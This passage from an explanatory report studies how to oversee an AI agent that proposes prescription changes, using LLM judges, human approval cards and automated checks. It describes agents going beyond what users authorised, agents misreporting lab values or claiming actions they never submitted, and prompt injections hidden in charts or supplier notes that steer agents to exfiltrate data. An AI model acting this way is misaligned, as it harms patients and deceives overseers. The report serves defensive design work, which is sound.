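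MedGuard prevented duplicates with all nine model configurations in this test, but it failed when its assumptions did not hold. In another 60 cases, searches temporarily could not find the stored record, and none of the four models tested completed any task correctly. MedGuard also did not make every agent safer overall. Across 202 cases with tool faults that required a write, forbidden changes to the record fell from 67 to 5 with one model but rose from 125 to 174 with another.

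A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that a program reuses when it repeats a request. Fire Arrow's white paper recommends one for every write tool, with the backend rejecting repeats, but gives no measurements. In the transaction above, the card number can serve as the key. The backend must check it as part of the write, because a separate search could miss a record that is not yet visible. The message to the patient also needs a key, or she may receive it twice and wonder whether her dose has gone up again.

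### What rollback cannot undo

Many FHIR servers keep old versions of a resource, so staff can restore a record after a mistake. Suppose the clinic has no rule against a fourfold increase, and the doctor approves a card for 40 mg when she meant 20 mg. When she notices the next morning, the server can mark the 40 mg prescription as an error and make the 10 mg one active again within seconds, but other people have already acted on the order.

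| Time | What happened | What the clinic must do besides restoring the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | The backend stored the 40 mg prescription | Nothing |
| 10:43 | The pharmacy received it | Send a cancellation and confirm that the pharmacy has seen it |
| 10:45 | The patient received a message about her new dose | Send a correction |
| 15:00 | The patient collected the tablets | Telephone her, because she may not read the correction in time |
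| 16:30 | A specialist's office received a copy of her medication list | Send a new list |

Restoring the old version can make matters worse for a while. The chart would again show 10 mg of lisinopril while the patient was taking 40 mg, so a doctor who saw her for low blood pressure that afternoon might not suspect the drug. The clinic should therefore keep the wrong prescription visible in the chart, marked as an error, and record that the pharmacy dispensed it.

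Fire Arrow points out that staff can review a wrong answer from a read-only agent, whereas a wrong action may be hard to reverse. A short delay before the clinic sends approved orders and messages would give the doctor time to notice a mistake. A ten-minute delay would make little difference to a routine blood-pressure prescription, but urgent drugs would need an exception. The agent service should also record where each order went, so that staff know whom to contact.

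### Another model as a checker

Because fixed rules can't recognise every error, a clinic might ask a second language model to check each proposal before the card appears. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six freely available models in this role. Ghafouri started with 193 correct MedAgentBench runs, 137 from agents and 56 that she scripted, and made 416 copies with one error in each, such as another patient's number, a dose multiplied by ten or a missing required laboratory check.

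The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. With only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they saw the agent's requests, its reasoning and the server's replies, they flagged about 6% of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones. Leaving out the agent's reasoning improved their detection of misreported values.

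Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker with access to the full record. It checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up the laboratory result before ordering a drug. The checker caught 71% of the errors, and a majority of the six judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%.

| Error | Cases | Caught by the checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
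| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check missing | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The two methods complement each other well. In every row but one, at least one of them caught all the cases, so the errors that both missed must all be misreported values. At a combined rate of 97%, they missed between 11 and 14 errors, or roughly one in five of the misreported values. A misreported potassium value could mislead the doctor in the lisinopril task. In nine of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noticed the discrepancy and still called the run safe. Kearns's suggestion of using software to check the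 value against the original result is a better control for this.

False alarms would be a daily problem. If 1% of proposals contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. In 1,000 proposals, it would catch about eight or nine real errors and raise 25 false alarms. The study does not establish how many false alarms the combination would produce. Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed her checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

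The experiment also leaves out much of what the lisinopril agent would face. The server executed none of the orders, each run contained a single planted error, and the tasks were short. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripted rather than produced by an agent. The charts contained no text written to deceive the judges, which read the same server replies as the agent and could be misled by the same malicious letter. No doctor took part, so the 97% refers to errors that the software flagged, not wrong prescriptions that someone stopped.

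## How often reviewers stop a bad action

A doctor has to approve or reject the card whether or not another model has checked the proposal. Few researchers have measured how often a person in that position stops a bad action, and none of the studies below used an agent that writes to patient records. The closest evidence comes from studies of programmers approving an agent's commands, members of the public supervising a digital assistant, and doctors checking draft messages, drug warnings and dictated notes. Catch rates ranged from about 5% to about 90%, depending on the reviewer and the task.

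### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an experiment with 1,053 testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They approved or rejected an agent's commands one at a time in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about their approvals. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

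Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full result:

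| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those, or about 5%. In this experiment, human review would have added almost nothing as a last layer of defence, although it is commonly expected to catch whatever the other layers let through. The testers had to answer every prompt, though, and someone who saw only a few might have been more alert.

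The result comes from coding, and the code was not the testers' own. They had less at stake than a doctor who knows her patient and signs the prescription. But a wrong dose can look ordinary, so it may be harder to spot than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Anthropic was also defending its own product, since it published the figures in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands or explain how Anthropic chose when each one appeared, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers who got through many prompts and those who did not.

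The 89% also doesn't show how many safe commands the check would have blocked. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, usually because the check wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reads every prompt carefully.

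Evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment but supports the same conclusion. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety software had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

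### Approval, automated review and written rules

A clinic might hope to improve human review by showing reviewers fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of doing this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day as it handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

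| Group | Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval, 34 people | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review, 44 people | A model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User-written rules, 35 people | The participant set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

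The model in the automated group referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. There was no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to ten made people more careful. Anthropic's check did much better because it blocked commands itself, while Yan's model could only refer actions to participants. A clinic should therefore not expect an automated checker that refers doubtful proposals to the doctor to help as much as one that blocks them.

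The rules did worst. A "never" rule stops an action without needing anyone's attention, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67%). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and nothing that the task required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

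It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. They saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan treats this part of the analysis as exploratory. The gap of about 20 percentage points between the rules and per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the smaller gap with automated review did not. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a clinic can't rely on doctors' impressions to judge whether its approval step works.

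For the lisinopril agent, this favours limits that rule out an action in advance. The backend blocks any dose increase when the latest potassium result is too high. This is effectively a "never" rule, and the clinic writes it once for everyone. If each doctor could choose between "never" and "ask me", most would probably choose "ask me".

Yan's study was small, and took participants about 11 minutes with no real money or data at risk. Some of the overreach was debatable. In the per-action group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of overreach. The study therefore partly measures whether participants agreed about what counted as overreach.

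Even so, 60% is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The prompts also gave the amount or the recipient and described each action in everyday language that takes no training to understand, such as "buy a $25 lounge pass".

### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are presumably safe. If one in 1,000 of an agent's proposed actions were harmful, a doctor who judged every one correctly would approve 99.9% of them, and a doctor who approved everything without reading would approve 100%, so the clinic could hardly tell the two apart by their approval rates.

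The same users show more clearly how they feel about the prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts disabled. Doctors would probably use a "don't ask again" button much the same way if their clinic gave them one.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives before the work begins and concerns something the user is likely to have an opinion about. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's data that people can review an agent's proposals properly rather than approve them by reflex. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad actions, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the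 work another way.

### Doctors and draft messages

Biro and colleagues tested doctors directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

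- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of 20 doctors missed the errors in each of four faulty AI-drafted patient portal messages, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, a doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35–45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

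At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least a fifth edited the draft and left the error in. In the lisinopril task, the draft might tell the patient to take the new 20 mg tablet as well as her old 10 mg one. A doctor could easily rewrite the greeting, feel that the message had been reviewed, and send it without correcting the dose.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects at real clinics used few of the AI-drafted messages and edited nearly all of those they used, so they were clearly not sending whatever the software produced. But these pilots often measured how much text the clinicians changed, which doesn't establish how many errors they caught.

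In Biro and colleagues' study, 90% of the doctors trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, according to Medical Economics. The researchers suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, the remaining errors could become harder to catch as the tool improves. The study was only a simulation with 20 doctors and four errors, so the average of two thirds is a rough figure.

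A wrong suggestion can also make doctors perform worse than they would with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

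| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The lisinopril request is safer in one respect, because the doctor chooses 20 mg before she sees the card and can compare the two. If she asked the agent to suggest a dose instead, she would be in much the same position as the radiologists.

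### Why doctors dismiss drug warnings

For decades, record systems have interrupted doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts.

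Many of these overrides are good decisions. Suppose the record system warns that the patient takes a potassium supplement, which is risky with a higher dose of lisinopril. The doctor is right to dismiss the warning if she told the patient that morning to stop taking the supplement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure 59.6% of the time, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement first. That is sensible, since a single high reading is a weak reason to change a dose.

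Poly and colleagues also collected judgements, mostly by pharmacists and doctors, of whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Risk in older patients | 14.3–57% |

The ranges are too wide to give a typical rate of mistakes. Hospitals use different alerts, and researchers judge overrides by different criteria. "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors give, is also hard to judge because it is a good reason only if somebody then does the blood test. But inappropriate overrides do harm patients. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for that harm reported more adverse drug events.

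Doctors who override 80% of alerts would not necessarily approve 80% of an agent's mistakes. An alert asks a doctor to reconsider her own order, so overriding it means trusting herself over the software, whereas approving a card means trusting the software. But both tasks are repetitive. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that if most prompts are irrelevant, clicking past them can become a habit, and doctors then miss the few that matter.

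The effort needed to dismiss a warning seems to matter too. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital where software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in a year.

| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
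| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the different kinds of problem at each level probably explain some of the difference. Doctors stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but less than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Even so, a reminder that stops one prescription in 100 provides almost no control. An approval card that doctors can accept with a single click, without giving a reason, requires less effort than the warnings in Shanghai did.

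### Who corrected the dictated notes

Dictation is the most encouraging case for human review. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, because the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from 217 notes in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which also reports who made the corrections.

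| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of those that were left. So most of the improvement came from people whose whole job was to correct the text, normally while listening to the recording. The doctors also had an advantage, because they had dictated the notes and knew what they meant to say. A doctor checking an agent's summary of a chart she hasn't read knows much less about what the summary should contain.

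Speech recognition errors are often easy to spot, too. In one note, the software turned a temperature of 36.7 degrees into "T3-T7 disease". Language models rarely produce anything so odd, so a better comparison for an error on an approval card is one that both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed. A patient was meant to take oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The signed note left out "as needed", so it read as an instruction to take the drug regularly.

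O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A reviewer would face the same difficulty if the lisinopril agent's summary left out a potassium result.

### A year of approval cards

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean for a clinic. Suppose its ten doctors see 200 cards a day between them, on 250 days a year. That makes 50,000 cards. If one in 1,000 would harm a patient, the clinic faces 50 harmful cards a year. With a catch rate *c*, the number that get through is

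N = 200 × 250 × 0.001 × (1 − c)

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Harmful cards stopped | Harmful cards approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 6.8 | 43.2 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Biro and colleagues' doctors | 33.4% | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Yan's per-action group | 59.6% | 29.8 | 20.2 |
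| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 44.5 | 5.5 |

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. At one in 100, every card count in the table would be ten times higher. The catch rates may also not transfer to this setting, and could be too high or too low.

Harmful cards would be much rarer in this clinic than in the studies of doctors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, four of the 18 drafts contained an error. With 20 cards a day, each doctor in the clinic would see a harmful one about once every 50 working days, after hundreds of correct ones. This rarity should make her less vigilant than the doctors in the experiment. But she would also know many of her patients and be responsible for the result, and 20 cards spread over a day are less tiring than 50 in one sitting. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

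Yan's per-action group spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. At that speed, a doctor would need less than three minutes a day for her 20 cards. Opening the original potassium result before each approval might take a minute, or 20 minutes a day. A clinic that wants careful review has to set aside time for it in the appointment schedule.

The kind of error may matter more than any of this. Suppose the mistake is visible on 20 of the 50 harmful cards, such as when the card says 40 mg and the doctor asked for 20 mg. The other 30 cards show exactly what she requested, but the agent's summary left out a result that would have changed her mind. A doctor who spotted 90% of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones would stop 18 cards, or 36%. If she spotted every visible mistake, she would still stop only 20. The split is invented, but in any clinic with both kinds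 of error, reading the cards more carefully can't catch the hidden ones.

The automated check looks far better in the table, but the table omits its drawbacks. At the 0.4% false alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier article, it would wrongly block about 200 safe cards a year, which ten doctors could probably tolerate if they can see the reason and appeal. The bigger problem is that Anthropic designed the check to stop coding agents from destroying or leaking things, and a prescription for the wrong dose does neither. Ghafouri's AI judges are closer to what the clinic needs, but they have been tested only on planted errors on a test server.

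At the overall rate of Anthropic's testers, doctors using the card would still stop about seven harmful actions a year, and a doctor who compares the dose with her own request may do considerably better. But the clinic shouldn't assume that she will notice a wrong figure just because it is on the card. For the agent-to-reviewer boundary, the score of 36, which assumes that doctors barely read the cards, is a safer starting point than the original 24.

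### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the design must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is modest. The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to test reviewers with planted errors. A developer could put a notice about automation bias on every card, and doctors might soon click past it as they do with other warnings. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which is more demanding, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that reviewers do stop bad actions. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk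 system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a clinic, support ought to include enough time to read the cards.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and the later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety certification. An agent that proposes doses would most likely come under the later date if the law treats it as a medical device. An agent that only drafts appointment reminders may not count as high-risk.

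## What a better approval card can and cannot fix

Many reviewers in these studies had little information about what they were approving. A command or a one-line description rarely shows what an action will do, and a clinic can easily put more on a card. But the card first has to be accurate, because more detail doesn't help if the card describes one prescription and the backend receives another.

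### What makes a card a control

The doctor's click should authorise exactly one write, the one she saw. An approval card has to meet four conditions before a clinic can count it as a security control:

- Trusted code draws the card from the exact request that will go to the backend, and never from the agent's description of it.
- The approval is valid only for that request.
- It works once, and only if an authenticated person with the right to prescribe gives it.
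- Any later change to the request cancels it.

Trusted code here means ordinary software whose behaviour neither the model nor any text in the chart can influence. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where approvals were looser than this and people approved one action while the software carried out another.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a FHIR prescription can hold the dose twice, as a number and as a sentence for people to read. A card that used only the number could show 20 mg while the pharmacy used the sentence and printed 40 mg on the label. The trusted code should therefore write the sentence from the number and refuse any request with content that the card doesn't show. The request also identifies the patient only by a reference such as "Patient/1234", so the code has to fetch the patient's name and date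 of birth from the backend.

Developers can get the raw data for an approval card quite easily. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a confirmation feature that pauses the agent and gives the developer's application the name of the function and the values the agent would pass to it. The application still has to turn these values into something a doctor can read.

For the other three conditions, the clinic can use a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if any part of the data changes:

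1. The agent service fixes the complete request, draws the card from it and calculates its hash.
2. When the doctor approves, the authorisation server issues an approval that contains the hash, her identity, the card number and an expiry time.
3. The backend calculates the hash of the request it receives. It refuses the write if the two hashes differ, if the approval has expired or if somebody has already used it.

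A programming error that skips the card can then no longer create a prescription, because the backend would reject a request without an approval. The hash does not stop an attacker who fully controls the agent service unless the record system itself displays the card and collects the approval.

### The European rule for payments

European banks already work under a rule of this kind. For online payments, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee. It leaves the choice of technology open but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). Most of its requirements have a close equivalent in the clinic.

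| Payment rule | Equivalent for the lisinopril card |
|---|---|
| The payer sees the amount and the payee | The doctor sees the patient, the drug, and the old and new doses |
| The code is specific to that amount and payee | The approval is specific to the whole request |
| The bank accepts the code only once | The backend accepts the approval only once |
| Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | Any change to the request cancels the approval |
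| The bank protects the displayed information from tampering | Neither the model nor a letter in the chart can alter the card |
| The payer proves her identity in two ways, such as a password and a phone | The doctor taps her staff badge as well as signing in |

The bank must also end a payer's online session after five minutes of inactivity. A similar limit in the clinic would give a colleague less time to approve a card in the doctor's unlocked browser.

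A clinic that adapts the rule has to make the approval cover every field of the prescription. The amount and the payee describe most of what matters about a payment, but the patient and the dose describe much less of a prescription. If the agent changed "20 mg once daily" to "20 mg four times daily" after the approval, the patient and the dose would stay the same, but the patient would take four times as much each day.

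A doctor who approves several orders at once needs an approval that covers each order separately. A payer can approve several payments together with a code specific to their total and the payees. But adding up the doses in several prescriptions gives a meaningless total, which would stay the same if the doses of two drugs were swapped.

The rule also covers only whether the bank makes the payment the customer agreed to, not whether that payment is wise. An accurate card has the same limit, because the patient's potassium level can make 20 mg dangerous, and that level is not part of the prescription.

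### A card for the lisinopril change

A good card therefore shows more than the write. One for the lisinopril task might look like this:

```
CHANGE A PRESCRIPTION                  Card 4411, valid until 10:50

Patient          Maria Example, born 14 March 1988, record 1234
Drug             lisinopril tablets, by mouth, once daily
Dose             10 mg  -->  20 mg
Dose history     10 mg since 3 June 2026
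Source of dose   Your request at 10:38: "raise her lisinopril to 20 mg"

Potassium        4.4 mmol/L    5 October 2026    clinic limit 5.0
Creatinine       78 umol/L     5 October 2026    76 in June
Follow-up test   NONE ORDERED

If you approve   The 10 mg prescription stops
                 The pharmacy receives the new one after 10 minutes
                 You can cancel until then
Separate card    Message to the patient

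[ Reject this dose ]   [ Make no change ]   [ Approve 20 mg ]
```

The agent service copies the values for potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) directly from the laboratory's results, so a distorted summary cannot hide them. If a recent result is missing, the card should show that it is missing. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) proposes a similar screen for reports on patients with long-term illnesses, which shows the source data beside each section of the draft and explicitly marks missing data.

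The follow-up line is meant to show doctors when the agent forgot to propose an order. Doctors normally repeat the blood test after raising a lisinopril dose, so the card has a fixed place for that test, and the software enters "none ordered" there if the agent didn't propose one. This only works for omissions that somebody foresaw. The clinic's doctors would have to decide which results and follow-up tests belong on the card for each common drug, and keep that list up to date. The card for a rarely used drug would probably not include these results and tests.

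Two of the buttons reject the proposal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. A doctor who thinks 20 mg is too much may want 15 mg, or she may have decided to leave the drug alone. With a single "Reject" button, the agent might propose 15 mg in either case. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, which is the purpose of the line about cancelling.

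### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built and tested a card that meets most of these conditions, though for a web browser that an AI agent operates. The agent fills in forms and clicks buttons on sites where the user has signed in. A malicious page can try to make it send money or private messages to a stranger. The design has five parts:

1. The browser labels all text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it.
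2. Before any action that the user may be unable to undo, ordinary software reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit.
3. The browser shows these values in its own window, which web pages cannot alter, and "Deny" is the default.
4. Fixed rules add a warning if the user's request didn't mention the recipient or the amount, or if the user had only asked for information.
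5. As the form leaves the browser, software compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the action if they differ.

The tests used 13 kinds of attack and 11 legitimate tasks, with four versions of the confirmation step.

| Confirmation step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt, using the web page's own description | 72% | 77% |
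| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| The same card without the labels in part 1 | 0% | 77% |

Without a confirmation step, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With the card, no attack succeeded on any model. The labels made no difference to that result, so the protection came from ordinary software that reads the real action, not from better model behaviour. The agents completed almost as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it.

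Irshad and colleagues, however, used a program instead of a person as the approver, and it rejected every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore means that the card flagged the harmful actions or the final comparison caught them, but it doesn't show that people would act on the warnings. With the card in place, the agents still reached the harmful action in 76% of attacks. If people approved 40% of those actions, as Yan's per-action group did, about 30% of attacks would succeed. If they approved 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 65% would. Both figures are rough, because those people saw different prompts and the final comparison would stop some attacks even if people approved them. Two of the models also account for 248 of the 293 trials in the main comparison, so the sample is narrower than the list of models suggests.

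The warning rule would be useful in the clinic. If the doctor typed 20 mg and the request contained 40 mg, the software would find no source for the 40 mg and add a warning. But the rule would also produce false warnings. If the doctor typed "double her lisinopril" and the request contained the correct dose of 20 mg, a simple text comparison would add a warning because she never typed that number.

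Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their card does not stop an agent from summarising a page wrongly, and cannot help a user who has been tricked into requesting the harmful action. Both limits apply to the most serious failure in the clinic's ranking, in which the doctor asks for 20 mg after reading a summary that omits the raised potassium. The card correctly shows her as the source of the dose and displays no warning. She can notice the omission only from the laboratory value on the lisinopril card, and the browser design has no equivalent of that value.

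### When every step looks harmless

Cards can also mislead a reviewer because they show one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

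The clinic's rule against more than doubling a dose has a similar gap. Three successive proposals could raise the patient's dose from 10 mg to 20 mg, then to 40 mg and 80 mg. Each proposal would comply with the rule, and each card would show an ordinary increase. The lisinopril card includes the dose history to show such a sequence.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for this problem. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact pending action. One sentence above the buttons describes the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, with links to the events that support it. Separate software records what the agent does and which data the agent used to make each file, so the sentence doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

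In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the proposals broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
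| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The ledger more than halved the share of unsafe approvals compared with the conventional prompt, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. A doctor with 20 cards a day would spend about 11 minutes on them instead of five and a half. If the same rates held in a clinic with 50 harmful cards a year, doctors would approve about 12 of them with the ledger and 27 or 28 with the conventional prompt.

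It is less clear how much of this reduction came from the ledger's layout. The log contained exactly the same facts as the ledger, listed in order of time. People made 66 unsafe approvals with the first screen, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger, so most of the drop appeared without the ledger's layout. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, so the layout may have had no effect.

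The main reason is that each screen had only 20 users. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 120 decisions on unsafe proposals provide much less information than decisions from 120 separate people would. Two or three participants who approved everything could account for the whole gap of ten. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance. A clinic can be fairly confident that reviewers need the relevant history, but less confident about how best to arrange it.

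The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals whichever screen they used. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four documents.

The ledger's users also rejected about one in seven safe proposals, compared with one in 12 for users of the short description. In the clinic, the doctor would have to write the order herself after each unnecessary rejection. Most of the cards real doctors see would be correct, so they would probably reject far fewer safe proposals but also catch fewer unsafe ones.

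The software behind the ledger performed better than the people using it. Hossain and colleagues ran two small models through 120 malicious tasks each and let the software block any action it judged forbidden or could not assess. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But the software needs a full record of what the agent did. In a test with parts of the record missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% when the record was complete.

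Nobody has tested what happens when the ledger's sentence is wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could create the automation bias they want to reduce. For that reason, a sentence such as "no results argue against this change" would be risky in the clinic. Showing the potassium value and letting the doctor judge is safer.

### Ten threats and what the card does about each

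Even an accurate, well-arranged card can help only when the agent proposes a write. The table applies to a card like the one for lisinopril, with an approval that the backend checks.

| Threat | What the card does | What the clinic needs besides the card |
|---|---|---|
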